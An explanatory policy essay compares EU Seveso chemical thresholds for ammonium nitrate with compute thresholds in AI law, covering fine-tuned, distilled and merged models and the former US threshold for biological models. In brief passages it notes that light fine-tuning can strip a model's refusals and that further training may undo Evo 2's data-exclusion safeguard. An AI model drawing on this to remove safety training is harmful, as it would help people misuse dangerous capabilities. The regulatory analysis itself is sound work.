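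The rule can, however, treat identical models differently. If the provider of a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP adds another 10^24, it then has a systemic-risk model. If another company adds the same amount, it does not become a provider, because its addition is only about 11 per cent of the original compute. The original model remains below the threshold, and nobody has to assess the systemic risks of the modified one.

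### Certainty for small companies, and cheap changes that matter

The main argument for the rule is that it leaves small companies alone. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and that a small modification should not burden them unduly. The rule also gives companies some certainty, because they can compare their planned compute with the threshold before they start, whereas a test based on capabilities would require them to evaluate the model before and after the modification.

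Most modifications fall far below the threshold, and the Commission expects few to meet it at present. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1 per cent of its pretraining compute. Another company could repeat that stage more than 30 times without becoming a provider.

A modification that uses little compute can change what a model can do, and so how dangerous it is. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, researchers raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 per cent with about 2 per cent of its original training compute. That was a narrow gain on one test. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, is stronger evidence. About 20 per cent of its compute went into training after pretraining, and its reasoning improved disproportionately. This later training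 used about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, so it would have fallen below the one-third mark if a second company had done it.

Erben and colleagues caution that a single model may not be representative, but they accept that techniques that use little compute can strengthen the capabilities that matter for systemic risk. Someone modifying a model may not need to add any capability, since a small amount of fine-tuning can teach it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

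The Commission could respond to such a case, because the one-third mark is only indicative and the test is whether the change was significant. It could also place the model in the systemic-risk class. But a company below the mark does not normally have to notify anyone, so the Commission would first have to find out about the modification.

Successive modifications are a further difficulty. Suppose three companies in turn each add 30 per cent to the compute of the model they receive. The final model has about 2.2 times the compute of the first, so more than half of its compute comes from the three companies. Yet each company is below the mark if it compares its work with the model it received. The guidelines have no separate rule for such a chain. The 2 per cent exemption for small, isolated quantities of chemicals has a similar weakness.

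### Small models trained on large ones

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less computation. It normally has its own parameters, so the developer is making a new model rather than modifying the old one.

When a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs, the EU's guidelines count the computation used to train the student and, if the outputs are not public, the computation used to generate them. They do not count the computation used to train the teacher. If a student with 8 billion parameters is trained on 5 trillion tokens generated by a 400-billion-parameter teacher, training the student takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP and generating the tokens takes 4 × 10^24. The total is about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the systemic-risk threshold, even if the teacher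 took 3 × 10^25 to train.

Counting the teacher's training would put every student of that teacher in the systemic-risk class, however little it had learned. There is also no reliable way to calculate what share of the teacher's compute a student benefited from. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, which used 17 models to produce one training dataset, many of them from companies that do not disclose their compute. The disadvantage of excluding the teacher's training is that the student's total then leaves out the computation that made its abilities possible.

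The result may be different when a provider distils its own model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and it treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. The provider's duties for a systemic-risk model might therefore also cover a smaller version distilled from it, although the guidelines do not say so explicitly.

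New York's original RAISE Act, as published by the State Senate, explicitly covered distilled models. It defined a frontier model as either one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. An early Senate version of the bill defined distillation broadly, to include any supervised training that used a larger model, or its output, to give a smaller model similar or equivalent capabilities.

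Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million. At that price, the $5 million test would have covered distilled models from about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, one-fourteenth of the main threshold. Because computation gets cheaper each year, distilled models trained with more and more compute would have stayed under $5 million and outside the law.

The March 2026 amendments removed the clause. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition and does not mention distillation. California had similarly narrowed its own bill. Late changes excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In either state, a student model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training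 uses more than 10^26 operations.

### Merged models and teams of copies

A developer can also merge models, for example by averaging the parameters of two that it trained separately. Under the EU's guidelines, the compute that went into both counts toward the merged model. Two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, neither in the systemic-risk class, therefore merge into a systemic-risk model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

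That total probably overstates what the merged model can do, because its abilities do not grow in proportion to the compute. Adding the totals can also count the same work twice. If both models began as copies of a base model that took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, and each then had another 10^24 of training, their totals add up to 1.2 × 10^25, although developers performed only 7 × 10^24 operations. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once. The guidelines do not address this issue.

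The experts also considered a larger case, in which a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into a single model that sends each piece of text to the most suitable parts. They suggested counting only the largest component, which would keep the total at 10^25 FLOP, but admitted that a developer could then hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's guidelines include the compute behind all the existing parameters, which would give 10^26 FLOP.

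The one-third rule is harder to apply when a company merges models that belong to others. Averaging the parameters of two downloaded models takes hardly any computation, so the company is far below the threshold if only that work counts as the modification. But it could be far above the threshold if the modification includes the training of the second model, as the guidelines' general rule on merging implies.

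Using several models together is different, because nobody changes their parameters. Erben and colleagues would not add up the compute of models that work as a group. They argue that a group makes better use of its members' strengths but typically has no new capabilities of its own. Copies are a simpler case, because a developer trains a model once and running a thousand copies of it adds nothing to the training compute. Letting one copy work longer on a problem can also improve its answers, and it adds no training compute either.

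The experts' argument concerns what kinds of task a group can do, but scale can matter even if those stay the same. A thousand copies of a model that can break into a computer could attack a thousand companies at once. The chemical scheme counts a thousand one-tonne drums of chlorine as 1,000 tonnes, whereas wide use of a model has no effect on its compute total. Wide use can still be relevant when the Commission places a model in the class by decision, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to a model's "reach".

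### A stock that can shrink and a history that cannot

An operator with 12 tonnes of chlorine and no other listed substances can leave the lower tier by selling 3 tonnes and shipping them off the site. Those 3 tonnes then count towards the buyer's total.

An AI developer cannot get back under a threshold this way, because training compute measures work already done. Compressing the parameters to save memory does not change the total. Neither does giving the model away, and every downloaded copy has the same training history. The provider can withdraw a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the market, but it cannot reduce that figure to 0.9 × 10^25.

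Safety training also adds to a model's compute total. If a developer with a model at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP used another 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train it to refuse requests for help with weapons, the model would become safer but cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because it is hard to separate from capability training and can itself improve capabilities. By contrast, a chemical operator who makes a site safer by keeping less chlorine there lowers the site's total.

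Past training compute is also harder to check than a stored quantity. An inspector can measure how much chlorine is in a tank, but can't tell from a model's parameters how many tokens the developer trained it on. The authorities have to rely on records and estimates. Erben and colleagues compared two ways of estimating training compute for 23 models, one based on the hardware used and the other on the size of the model and its training data. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The EU has a fallback rule for cases where the compute is unknown, but buyers of chlorine don't need one because they can weigh what they have bought.

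The chemical summation rule adds up the different hazards held by one operator. AI law has no equivalent and totals the compute for each model individually. A company with five separate models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore has no systemic-risk model under the compute test, although training all five took 4.5 times the threshold amount. The difference is partly justified, because one fire can release several chemicals, while a failure in one model does not normally cause a failure in another. This justification is weaker when a company connects its models so that they pass work to one another.

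New York's original law came closest to using a company-wide total. Before the switch to a revenue test, it defined a large developer partly as a company that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute. But the company also had to have trained at least one frontier model, so a company with only smaller models would not have qualified, however much their compute cost altogether.

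## Ammonium nitrate: one chemical with four thresholds

Unlike AI laws, which count every operation the same, Seveso III treats some ammonium nitrate more strictly than the rest. Farmers spread this white salt as fertiliser, and quarries mix it with fuel oil to make an explosive. The directive lists it four times, and duties begin at between 10 and 5,000 tonnes, depending on the entry.

Suppose a warehouse holds 400 tonnes of ammonium nitrate and nothing else on the list. Its legal position depends on the grade.

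| Grade | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) | Position of 400 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound fertiliser that can keep decomposing on its own | 5,000 | 10,000 | Outside the scheme |
| Fertiliser grade | 1,250 | 5,000 | Outside the scheme |
| Technical grade | 350 | 2,500 | Lower tier |
| Off-specification material, and fertiliser that fails the detonation test | 10 | 50 | Upper tier |

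An operator with 400 tonnes of rejected material has eight times the upper-tier quantity and must write a safety report and an emergency plan, while an operator with the same amount of sound fertiliser does not have to notify the authorities.

### What separates the grades

The notes to the European Union's list sort ammonium nitrate by nitrogen content, purity and behaviour in tests. Pure ammonium nitrate is 35 per cent nitrogen by weight, so a product's nitrogen content shows how much ammonium nitrate it contains. A product with 28 per cent nitrogen from ammonium nitrate is 80 per cent ammonium nitrate, and one with 24.5 per cent is 70 per cent.

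Compound fertilisers contain phosphate or potash as well as ammonium nitrate. The 5,000-tonne entry covers those that contain up to 70 per cent ammonium nitrate and keep decomposing once decomposition has started. Laboratories test for this by heating one end of a trough of fertiliser, removing the heat and watching whether the decomposition spreads. To fall under this entry, products with more than 45 per cent ammonium nitrate must also either contain very little combustible material or pass a detonation test.

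Fertiliser grade generally means more than 70 per cent ammonium nitrate. The cut-off is 80 per cent if the rest is limestone or a similar mineral, and 45 per cent if the ammonium nitrate is mixed with ammonium sulphate. The product must pass the detonation test, in which a laboratory packs a sample into a steel tube, sets off an explosive charge at one end and measures how far the detonation travels.

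Technical-grade material is used mainly to make explosives. It does not have to pass the detonation test, but if it is more than 80 per cent ammonium nitrate, it may contain no more than 0.2 per cent combustible substances, or 800 kilograms in 400 tonnes. The entry also covers solutions in water with more than 80 per cent ammonium nitrate.

The 10-tonne entry covers material that a factory has rejected, products that users have sent back because they no longer meet the specification, and fertiliser that fails the detonation test.

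These products often have nearly the same chemistry. *Ammonium Nitrate Safety*, Wood and Duffield's summary of a 2002 workshop at the Joint Research Centre, explains that much of the difference between them comes from their physical form. Manufacturers make fertiliser granules dense so that they absorb few contaminants and resist detonation. They make technical granules porous so that they soak up fuel oil, which also makes them easier to detonate. At a density of one gram per cubic centimetre, a heap of fertiliser would have to be more than seven metres across to sustain a detonation, though a change in density of a tenth of a gram per cubic centimetre can alter that figure greatly.

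The main danger from compound fertiliser, by contrast, is the toxic gases it gives off when it decomposes. In France in 1987, fumes from a store of 1,450 tonnes forced 20,000 people from their homes.

The 350-tonne threshold for technical grade is harder to justify. Manufacturers deliberately make technical grade sensitive, yet its threshold is 35 times that of fertiliser that fails the detonation test. One possible reason is that technical grade has a known composition and limited combustible content, whereas the composition of rejected material may be unknown. Participants at the workshop also heard a proposal to lower the threshold for technical grade to 10 tonnes. A Dutch survey had found that many operators storing it knew little about its hazards, and that some of their warehouses had a risk of detonation. The legislators left the threshold at 350 tonnes.

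The summation rule also counts each grade against its own threshold. A site with 600 tonnes of fertiliser grade is at 0.48 of the lower-tier threshold for that grade. If it also keeps 6 tonnes of rejected material, about 1 per cent of its stock, that adds 0.6 and brings the sum to 1.08, so the site enters the lower tier.

### Entries stricter or looser than the category

The quantities for a named substance replace those for its hazard category, and can be lower or higher. The table compares the quantities for some named substances with those that would otherwise apply.

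| Substance | Named entry, lower/upper (tonnes) | Without the entry (tonnes) | Effect at the upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 10 / 25 | 50 / 200 | 8 times stricter |
| Methyl isocyanate | none / 0.15 | 5 / 20 at the strictest | At least 133 times stricter |
| Arsenic trioxide | none / 0.1 | 5 / 20 at the strictest | At least 200 times stricter |
| Diesel | 2,500 / 25,000 | 200 / 500 | 50 times looser |
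| Ammonium nitrate, technical grade | 350 / 2,500 | 50 / 200 | 12.5 times looser |
| Ammonium nitrate, off-specification | 10 / 50 | 50 / 200 | 4 times stricter |

Past accidents explain some of the strict entries. After the Bhopal leak, a 1987 amendment lowered the thresholds for methyl isocyanate, chlorine and phosgene, among others, according to the Institute for European Environmental Policy. Methyl isocyanate has no lower-tier quantity, so all of a site's duties under that entry start at 150 kilograms.

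Diesel and petrol have high thresholds partly because, according to the Seveso Expert Group, the technology for handling them is highly standardised and legislators wanted to keep small petrol stations out of the scheme. An expert working group had found that petroleum products do less environmental damage per tonne than other substances in the environmental categories, and it recommended thresholds of 2,000 and 5,000 tonnes. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) raised these to 2,500 and 25,000 tonnes to avoid an undue burden on industry and the authorities.

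The proposal also explains how the recommended thresholds for carcinogens were chosen. The threshold at the time was one kilogram. The working group on carcinogens calculated that "equivalence of harm" with other substances would give about 5 and 20 tonnes, but it recommended 0.5 and 2 tonnes because the public was worried about carcinogens and the scientific data were incomplete. The recommended lower-tier threshold of 0.5 tonnes was still 500 times the old one, which had brought in hospitals and research institutes that nobody had meant to regulate.

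A named quantity therefore depends on more than how dangerous the substance is, which is another reason to treat the shares in the summation rule as only roughly comparable.

Named entries usually apply whatever the storage conditions, so the threshold for a named gas still applies when it is stored as a hot liquid under pressure. Seven entries are exceptions. One of them, propylamine, is a flammable liquid with thresholds of 500 and 2,000 tonnes, but above its boiling point the thresholds for its category apply instead, at 10 and 50 tonnes. A site with 100 tonnes could therefore be outside the scheme or in the upper tier, depending on the tank's temperature.

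### The gap that Toulouse exposed

Before 2003 the list had only two entries for ammonium nitrate, one for industrial grades at 350 and 2,500 tonnes and one for fertilisers at 1,250 and 5,000 tonnes. Neither mentioned rejected material. In September 2001 a store holding between 300 and 400 tonnes of such material exploded at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse, France.

The following month the French government told the other member states that this was probably less than both lower-tier thresholds. In its memorandum, the Council of the European Union's *Directive 96/82/EC(SEVESO II)* (2001), it asked them to consider lowering the thresholds. The European Commission was already preparing amendments in response to a fireworks explosion in the Netherlands and a cyanide spill in Romania, but it left ammonium nitrate out of them. It pointed out that the directive had fully covered the Toulouse site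 and said it would reconsider once the investigations had finished.

French inspectors then found that most production and storage sites had not identified the risks of substandard ammonium nitrate. This finding was part of the evidence at the 2002 workshop, where about 90 people from government and industry discussed several ways to change the list. One proposal was to treat the purest grades as oxidisers (substances that feed a fire), with thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes, and another was to treat them as explosives, with thresholds of 10 and 50 tonnes. The EU eventually adopted a narrower proposal, which applied the explosives thresholds only to off-specification material.

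A committee report for the European Parliament (2002) proposed the four pairs of figures in June 2002. *Directive 2003/105/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2003), the final law, adopted them in December 2003 and gave member states until July 2005 to comply. It also lowered the concentration above which solutions fall under the technical-grade entry, from 90 to 80 per cent ammonium nitrate. The Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019) traces the change to the inquiries that followed the explosion.

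Under the new entry, 300 tonnes of rejects would have been six times the upper-tier quantity. The parliamentary report claimed that the accident could have been prevented if operators had complied with such thresholds. That is doubtful, because the factory already had upper-tier duties for its other chemicals. Its operator had submitted safety reports that covered accidents with toxic substances but, according to the French memorandum, never an explosion of ammonium nitrate. The European Parliament's own report said that no safety report had covered the building that exploded and that the operator had not reviewed its ammonium nitrate hazard study since 1995. A separate entry might have drawn attention to the store, but the operator should have assessed it anyway. The amendment made more difference to sites with large stocks of rejects and little else, which the old list could miss entirely.

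The EU's 2003 directive also states that the rules should not apply to farms and other end users where deteriorated fertiliser is waiting for collection. A farm cooperative with 60 tonnes of spoiled fertiliser is therefore outside the scheme, but the reprocessing plant that receives the same 60 tonnes is in the upper tier.

### What a list needs in order to work

Operators and inspectors have to agree on what a substance is before they can look up its threshold. This is easier for chemicals than for most things, but it still takes rules. The Seveso Expert Group decided that a fertiliser's ammonium nitrate content includes all matching ammonium and nitrate ions, even if they came from different salts, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the ammonium nitrate entry by mixing ammonium sulphate with potassium nitrate. The group also decided that a substance that fits two named entries takes the lower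 thresholds. A depot with 1,000 tonnes of methanol for use as fuel is therefore in the lower tier, because it cannot use the 2,500-tonne threshold for alternative fuels.

When a product's composition does not show how dangerous it is, the list depends on a test that different laboratories can repeat with the same result. The detonation test is imperfect for this purpose. Wood and Duffield report that it shows only whether a product passes, so a fertiliser that barely passes has the same threshold as one that passes easily. The workshop also could not establish the precise basis for the traditional 28 per cent nitrogen limit, above which regulators assumed that ammonium nitrate had significant explosive properties.

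Enforcement was also weak. At the time, a trader could fairly easily attach the certificate from a good batch to a bad one. France tested a small number of shipments passing through its ports and found that perhaps 10 per cent or more did not conform. A fertiliser with a false certificate would have a threshold of 1,250 tonnes instead of 10.

A long accident record helps regulators decide which differences matter. Wood and Duffield list 18 ammonium nitrate accidents between 1954 and 2000. Ten involved ordinary fertiliser, and the only death among them resulted from a road collision. Five involved compound fertiliser, which decomposed each time without exploding. The other three involved technical-grade material or hot solution, and all three caused fatal explosions. These three accidents all happened on roads, two of them with fuel close by. The numbers are small, but the overall pattern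 fits the order of the thresholds.

Despite this record, regulators did not list rejected material until a store of it had exploded. The European Commission had argued in 2001, when discussing mining, that extending safety law step by step only after accidents was contrary to the precautionary principle.

A list of AI models would be harder to maintain in all these respects. A model's name is a poor guide to what it can do, since a little fine-tuning can change its behaviour. Test results for dangerous abilities depend on how testers prompt the model and which tools they give it. AI also has a much shorter accident record than ammonium nitrate, of which manufacturers were making more than 20 million tonnes a year by 1998. The closest AI rules have come to a named entry is a separate, lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

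## Biological models and the 10^23 threshold

Some AI models learn from DNA or proteins instead of text. Biologists can write either as a string of letters, and a model trained on billions of these strings learns to predict missing letters, much as a language model predicts words. It can then estimate what a mutation will do, or propose a protein that does not exist in nature. Researchers use such models to design medicines and enzymes, but someone could also use them to design a toxin or make a virus more dangerous.

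In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 operations for AI models in general and a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

### What the order required

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing models that could do serious harm as well as good. A company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model's parameters and how it protected them, and share the results of tests designed to find dangerous behaviour. These included any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop, acquire or use. The order did not require companies to run these tests or withhold a model that did badly.

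The Secretary was supposed to decide which models the duty covered. Until then, it applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to any model trained with more than 10^23 operations "using primarily biological sequence data".

The Department of Commerce sent a first mandatory survey to companies in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal covered only models above 10^26 and left biological models to "a separate survey". It is unclear whether the department ever sent that survey. The law review article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. The biological threshold therefore lasted less than 15 months and may never have led to a report.

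Nothing similar has replaced it. The AI laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois have no compute threshold for biology, and officials do not appear to have proposed one in 2026.

### Why the figure was so low

Neither the order's reporting section nor the proposed rule explains the choice of 10^23. The most likely reason is that biological models were trained with much less compute than general ones. In early 2024 the research group Epoch AI found one biological model above the threshold and more than a dozen within a factor of ten of it (*Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*). No general model was known to have reached 10^26. Each threshold was therefore close to the compute used to train the largest models of its kind, and a single threshold of 10^26 would have left out every biological model.

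GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* also distinguishes the dangers of chatbots from those of biological tools. The worry about chatbots is that they could help novices carry out an attack, whereas some biological tools could advance the science and make deadlier attacks possible. The paper warns that reporting rules designed with chatbots in mind may do little to address the risks from these tools.

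In the Seveso list, a low threshold for a named substance, such as methyl isocyanate, usually means that each tonne is especially dangerous. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, but no accident or calculation showed that an operation used to train on DNA was a thousand times as dangerous as one used to train on text. If the threshold only reflected the size of biological models, their growth could be a reason to raise it, but growth alone would not be a reason if the threshold reflected danger.

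### Which models are above 10^23

The table lists the best-known biological models at or above the threshold. Evo 2 is a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners. Its two compute figures were calculated as 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, gives the parameter and token counts. The figure for ESM3 comes from *ESM3*, the announcement by its developer, EvolutionaryScale.

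| Model | Trained on | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, larger version | DNA | 40 billion | About 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 98 billion | More than 10^24 | More than 10 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 100 billion | About 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| Evo 2, smaller version | DNA | 7 billion | About 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 |

Whether the smaller Evo 2 is covered depends on how its parameter count is rounded. Training exactly 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens would take 1.008 × 10^23 operations, which is just over the threshold, but training 6.9 billion would take 9.9 × 10^22.

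AlphaFold, the best-known AI system in biology, predicts the shapes of proteins. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* reports that Evo 2 used about 150 times as much compute as AlphaFold, which would put AlphaFold at roughly 1.5 × 10^22 operations, well below the 10^23 threshold.

There is no complete newer count of biological models above 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196 models released since September 2024, which includes compute estimates for only a small subset of them, ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Few of the models probably exceed 10^23 FLOP, because most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. A model with one billion parameters would need to train on nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, almost twice as many as the larger Evo 2 model used.

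Growth has also slowed. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that the compute used to train the largest protein language models has grown roughly 3.7-fold a year since about 2021. At that rate, a biological model would reach 10^26 about three years after Evo 2. The estimate is rough, since only 163 of the 361 models in that dataset had a compute figure.

For now, the larger Evo 2 model's training compute is about 1/45 of the American states' threshold. It is far above the EU's indicative threshold of 10^23, but a model that generates only DNA would probably not count as general-purpose.

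A university could afford a training run of 10^23 operations. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $104 million, including an allowance for failed attempts. At the same price per operation, 10^23 would cost about $100,000. Epoch AI's newer estimate is much higher, in the high millions of dollars for 10^24, which suggests under a million dollars for 10^23.

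Universities produce most published biological models. The order placed its reporting duty on "companies", but the Department of Commerce's proposed definition of a company could include universities and research centres. The old Seveso threshold for carcinogens had a similar effect on research institutes.

### An ingredient instead of a finished product

The Seveso list classifies ammonium nitrate by its composition and by how it behaves, for instance in a detonation test. The biological threshold was based only on what went into the model and included no test of how the model behaved.

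The order also did not define "primarily" or "biological sequence data", whereas the ammonium nitrate entries give limits of 45, 70 and 80 per cent. If "primarily" means more than half of the training tokens, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on one trillion protein tokens is covered, because its training uses 6 × 10^23 operations. If the developer adds 1.1 trillion tokens of ordinary text, the total rises to about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, but protein data falls to 48 per cent of the tokens. The model would then no longer count as biological and would need 10^26 operations to be covered.

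Diluting a poison with enough water can also take it out of its Seveso category, but the mixture is then less poisonous. Adding text to the training data leaves the protein data in place, and the model may learn just as much from it.

Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter language model for science, used more than 10^23 operations and had protein and gene databases in its training data. Epoch AI concluded that the biological threshold probably did not cover it, because most of its data was text. Epoch AI also considered a general model trained with 10^25 operations on about ten trillion tokens, which could include all of the roughly seven billion protein sequences then in public databases. If these averaged 200 letters each, with one token per letter, they would make up 14 per cent of the training data. Training on the proteins alone would take 1.4 × 10^24 operations, 14 times the biological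 threshold, but the model would still not be covered.

The threshold could also cover harmless models. Most biological sequences have nothing to do with disease. In UniProtKB, a large protein database, 97 per cent of sequences come from organisms made of cells and about 2 per cent from viruses, only some of which are known to cause disease. Developers would have had to report a model trained on crop genomes with 2 × 10^23 operations, but not one trained entirely on dangerous viruses with fewer than 10^23 operations.

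The threshold also did not depend on who could use a model. Anyone can download both versions of Evo 2, and Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an account of the model's first year, reports more than 100,000 downloads from one website. EvolutionaryScale published the parameters of only a small version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion of them, and offered access to some of its models through an online service. A company can monitor users of such a service or refuse them access, but it cannot do either to people who already have the parameters.

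### Whether compute predicts dangerous ability

More computation seems to make biological models better at some tasks. EvolutionaryScale found that larger versions of ESM3 could solve harder design problems, such as creating a protein that holds particular atoms in specified positions. Brixi and colleagues found that the larger Evo 2 model predicted DNA sequences better than the smaller one. Each comparison was within one family of models and measured general skill, not the ability to cause harm.

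Epoch AI concludes that, across different biological models, the amount and quality of data seem to limit them more than compute does, and that compute may be even less relevant to misuse. Evo 2, for example, did poorly on practical tasks when its developers trained it on raw genomes of complex organisms, which consist mostly of DNA that does not code for proteins. They got better results by concentrating on DNA in and around genes.

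Evo 2 is also the clearest evidence that a model can be far above the threshold and still lack a particular dangerous ability. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data. The model's predictions of how mutations affect proteins matched laboratory measurements fairly well for human and bacterial proteins, but showed no correlation with them for proteins from viruses that infect people. When the developers tried to make the model produce such viral proteins, the results were essentially random.

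The same amount of training compute therefore produced real ability in one area and almost none in another. But the developers warn that further training for a specific task may undo the protection. Epoch AI makes the same point about any model with public parameters, because a user can train it on the missing data. That training would add little to the compute total.

Training compute also doesn't measure the effect of using several models together. In one experiment, Evo 2 generated many short pieces of DNA, two other models scored them, and the researchers' software kept the best and repeated the process. The designs improved as Evo 2 generated more candidates, but none of these steps added to its training compute.

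### Other ways to choose the models

Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *AI and biosecurity*, propose mandatory rules for a narrow set of advanced biological models. They do not think voluntary risk assessment will be enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, often know little about biosecurity and have no standard way to evaluate the risks. One group they would start with is models trained with very large amounts of compute, such as 10^26 operations. That threshold would exempt university laboratories, but also Evo 2 and every other model in the table.

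A threshold based on training data would be closer to the source of the danger. A law could cover any model, however small, trained on more than a certain amount of data about viruses that infect people. The developer would know before training whether the rules applied. Executive Order 14110 took a step in this direction by commissioning a study of the security risks of using government-held biological data, especially data on pathogens, to train AI.

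A data threshold would probably also cover work that protects people, because that work uses the same data. EvolutionaryScale describes a project in which BioNTech and InstaDeep trained an earlier ESM model further on coronavirus proteins. The resulting model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. A data threshold would also be hard to enforce against someone who downloads an open model and trains it privately, and regulators would have to keep the list of sensitive data up to date.

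Regulators could instead test what a model can do. This is the closest equivalent to the detonation test, and it would distinguish Evo 2 from a similar model trained on human viruses. But few developers have experience with such tests. In Epoch AI's database, 2.3 per cent of models report tests for dangerous abilities, and about two-thirds of those are large general-purpose language models. A small laboratory might lack the expertise, and a published model would need retesting whenever someone trained it further. The result also comes only after training, when the developer has already spent the money and could have lost control of the parameters.

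Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, recommend using compute to decide which general models need closer examination, then tests to decide what safeguards those models need. They are unsure whether this would work in biology. A compute threshold makes sense only if risk in the field rises with compute and the number of developers above the threshold is manageable. Specialised biological tools may meet neither condition, since they depend heavily on data quality and need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general models. They think a threshold is more justified for large language models of biology, such as ESM3, though there is also little evidence on how these improve with compute.

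Another approach is to regulate the step between a design and a real organism or molecule. Someone who designs a dangerous DNA sequence on a computer still has to make it, often by ordering it from a company. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan relies on these companies to screen orders, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. Screening works whichever model someone used and needs no compute threshold, but it is harder when a design is unlike any known sequence. ESM3 generated a working fluorescent protein whose sequence was only 58 per cent similar to its nearest known relative. That protein is harmless, but a screening system that checks for close matches to known dangerous sequences could miss a harmful sequence equally different from them.

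### Why no other field got its own figure

Executive Order 14110 had a separate test for models that could help with cyberattacks. It told the Department of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained such models. But the interim threshold was again 10^26 operations, with an added condition on the size of the computing cluster.

A lower figure would have made less sense for cybersecurity than for biology. Biological sequences are a distinct kind of data, and many specialised models are trained on little else. But most general language models are trained partly on computer code, and the ability to find weaknesses in software comes from general skill at programming and reasoning. A threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on code would cover many ordinary programming assistants but could miss a more capable general model trained mostly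 on other text.

The design of small molecules, such as drugs, is one of the two largest categories in Epoch AI's database, and many models in that category learn from chemical structures instead of DNA or protein sequences. The order listed both chemical and biological weapons among the dangers it was meant to address, but a model trained only on chemical structures would have needed 10^26 operations to be covered.

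## Three ammonium nitrate explosions and the link between tonnage and harm

The compute threshold for biological models was set without an accident record to draw on. Ammonium nitrate has such a record, so the amount stored at a site can be compared with the harm an explosion did. Investigators have closely studied three explosions: Toulouse in France (2001), West in Texas (2013) and Beirut in Lebanon (2020).

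### How much was there and how much exploded

At Toulouse, only part of the store's 300 to 400 tonnes of rejected ammonium nitrate detonated. The French Ministry of Sustainable Development's *Explosion in the AZF fertilizer plant* (2013) puts the amount at 20 to 120 tonnes. The whole factory could store about 31,000 tonnes. The blast killed 31 people, ten of them outside the factory, and damaged more than 25,000 homes.

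Engineers express the force of an explosion as the weight of TNT that would have done the same damage. The estimate for Toulouse is 20 to 40 tonnes. A tonne of pure ammonium nitrate is equivalent to about 0.4 tonnes of TNT. At that rate, 50 to 100 tonnes must have detonated at Toulouse, which is in the upper part of the ministry's range.

The explosion in Texas happened at a small fertiliser dealer in a town of 2,800 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) estimates that the building held 36 to 54 tonnes of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate and that a railcar outside held another 91. About 20 minutes after the first report of a fire, roughly 27 tonnes in the main bin exploded with the force of about 11 tonnes of TNT. US Army engineers estimated 5 to 10 tonnes of TNT from the size of the crater. The blast overturned the railcar, but its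 load did not detonate. Fifteen people died, 12 of them emergency responders.

In Beirut, a cargo of about 2,750 tonnes had been in a port warehouse for almost six years when a fire broke out there. The explosion killed 218 people, wounded 7,000 and damaged 77,000 apartments, according to Human Rights Watch's *They Killed Us from the Inside* (2021). The FBI concluded that only about 552 tonnes had exploded, as Middle East Eye's *FBI says chemicals in Beirut blast only a fraction of original shipment* (2021) reports. A senior Lebanese official mentioned theories that the rest had been stolen or that the blast had thrown it out to sea.

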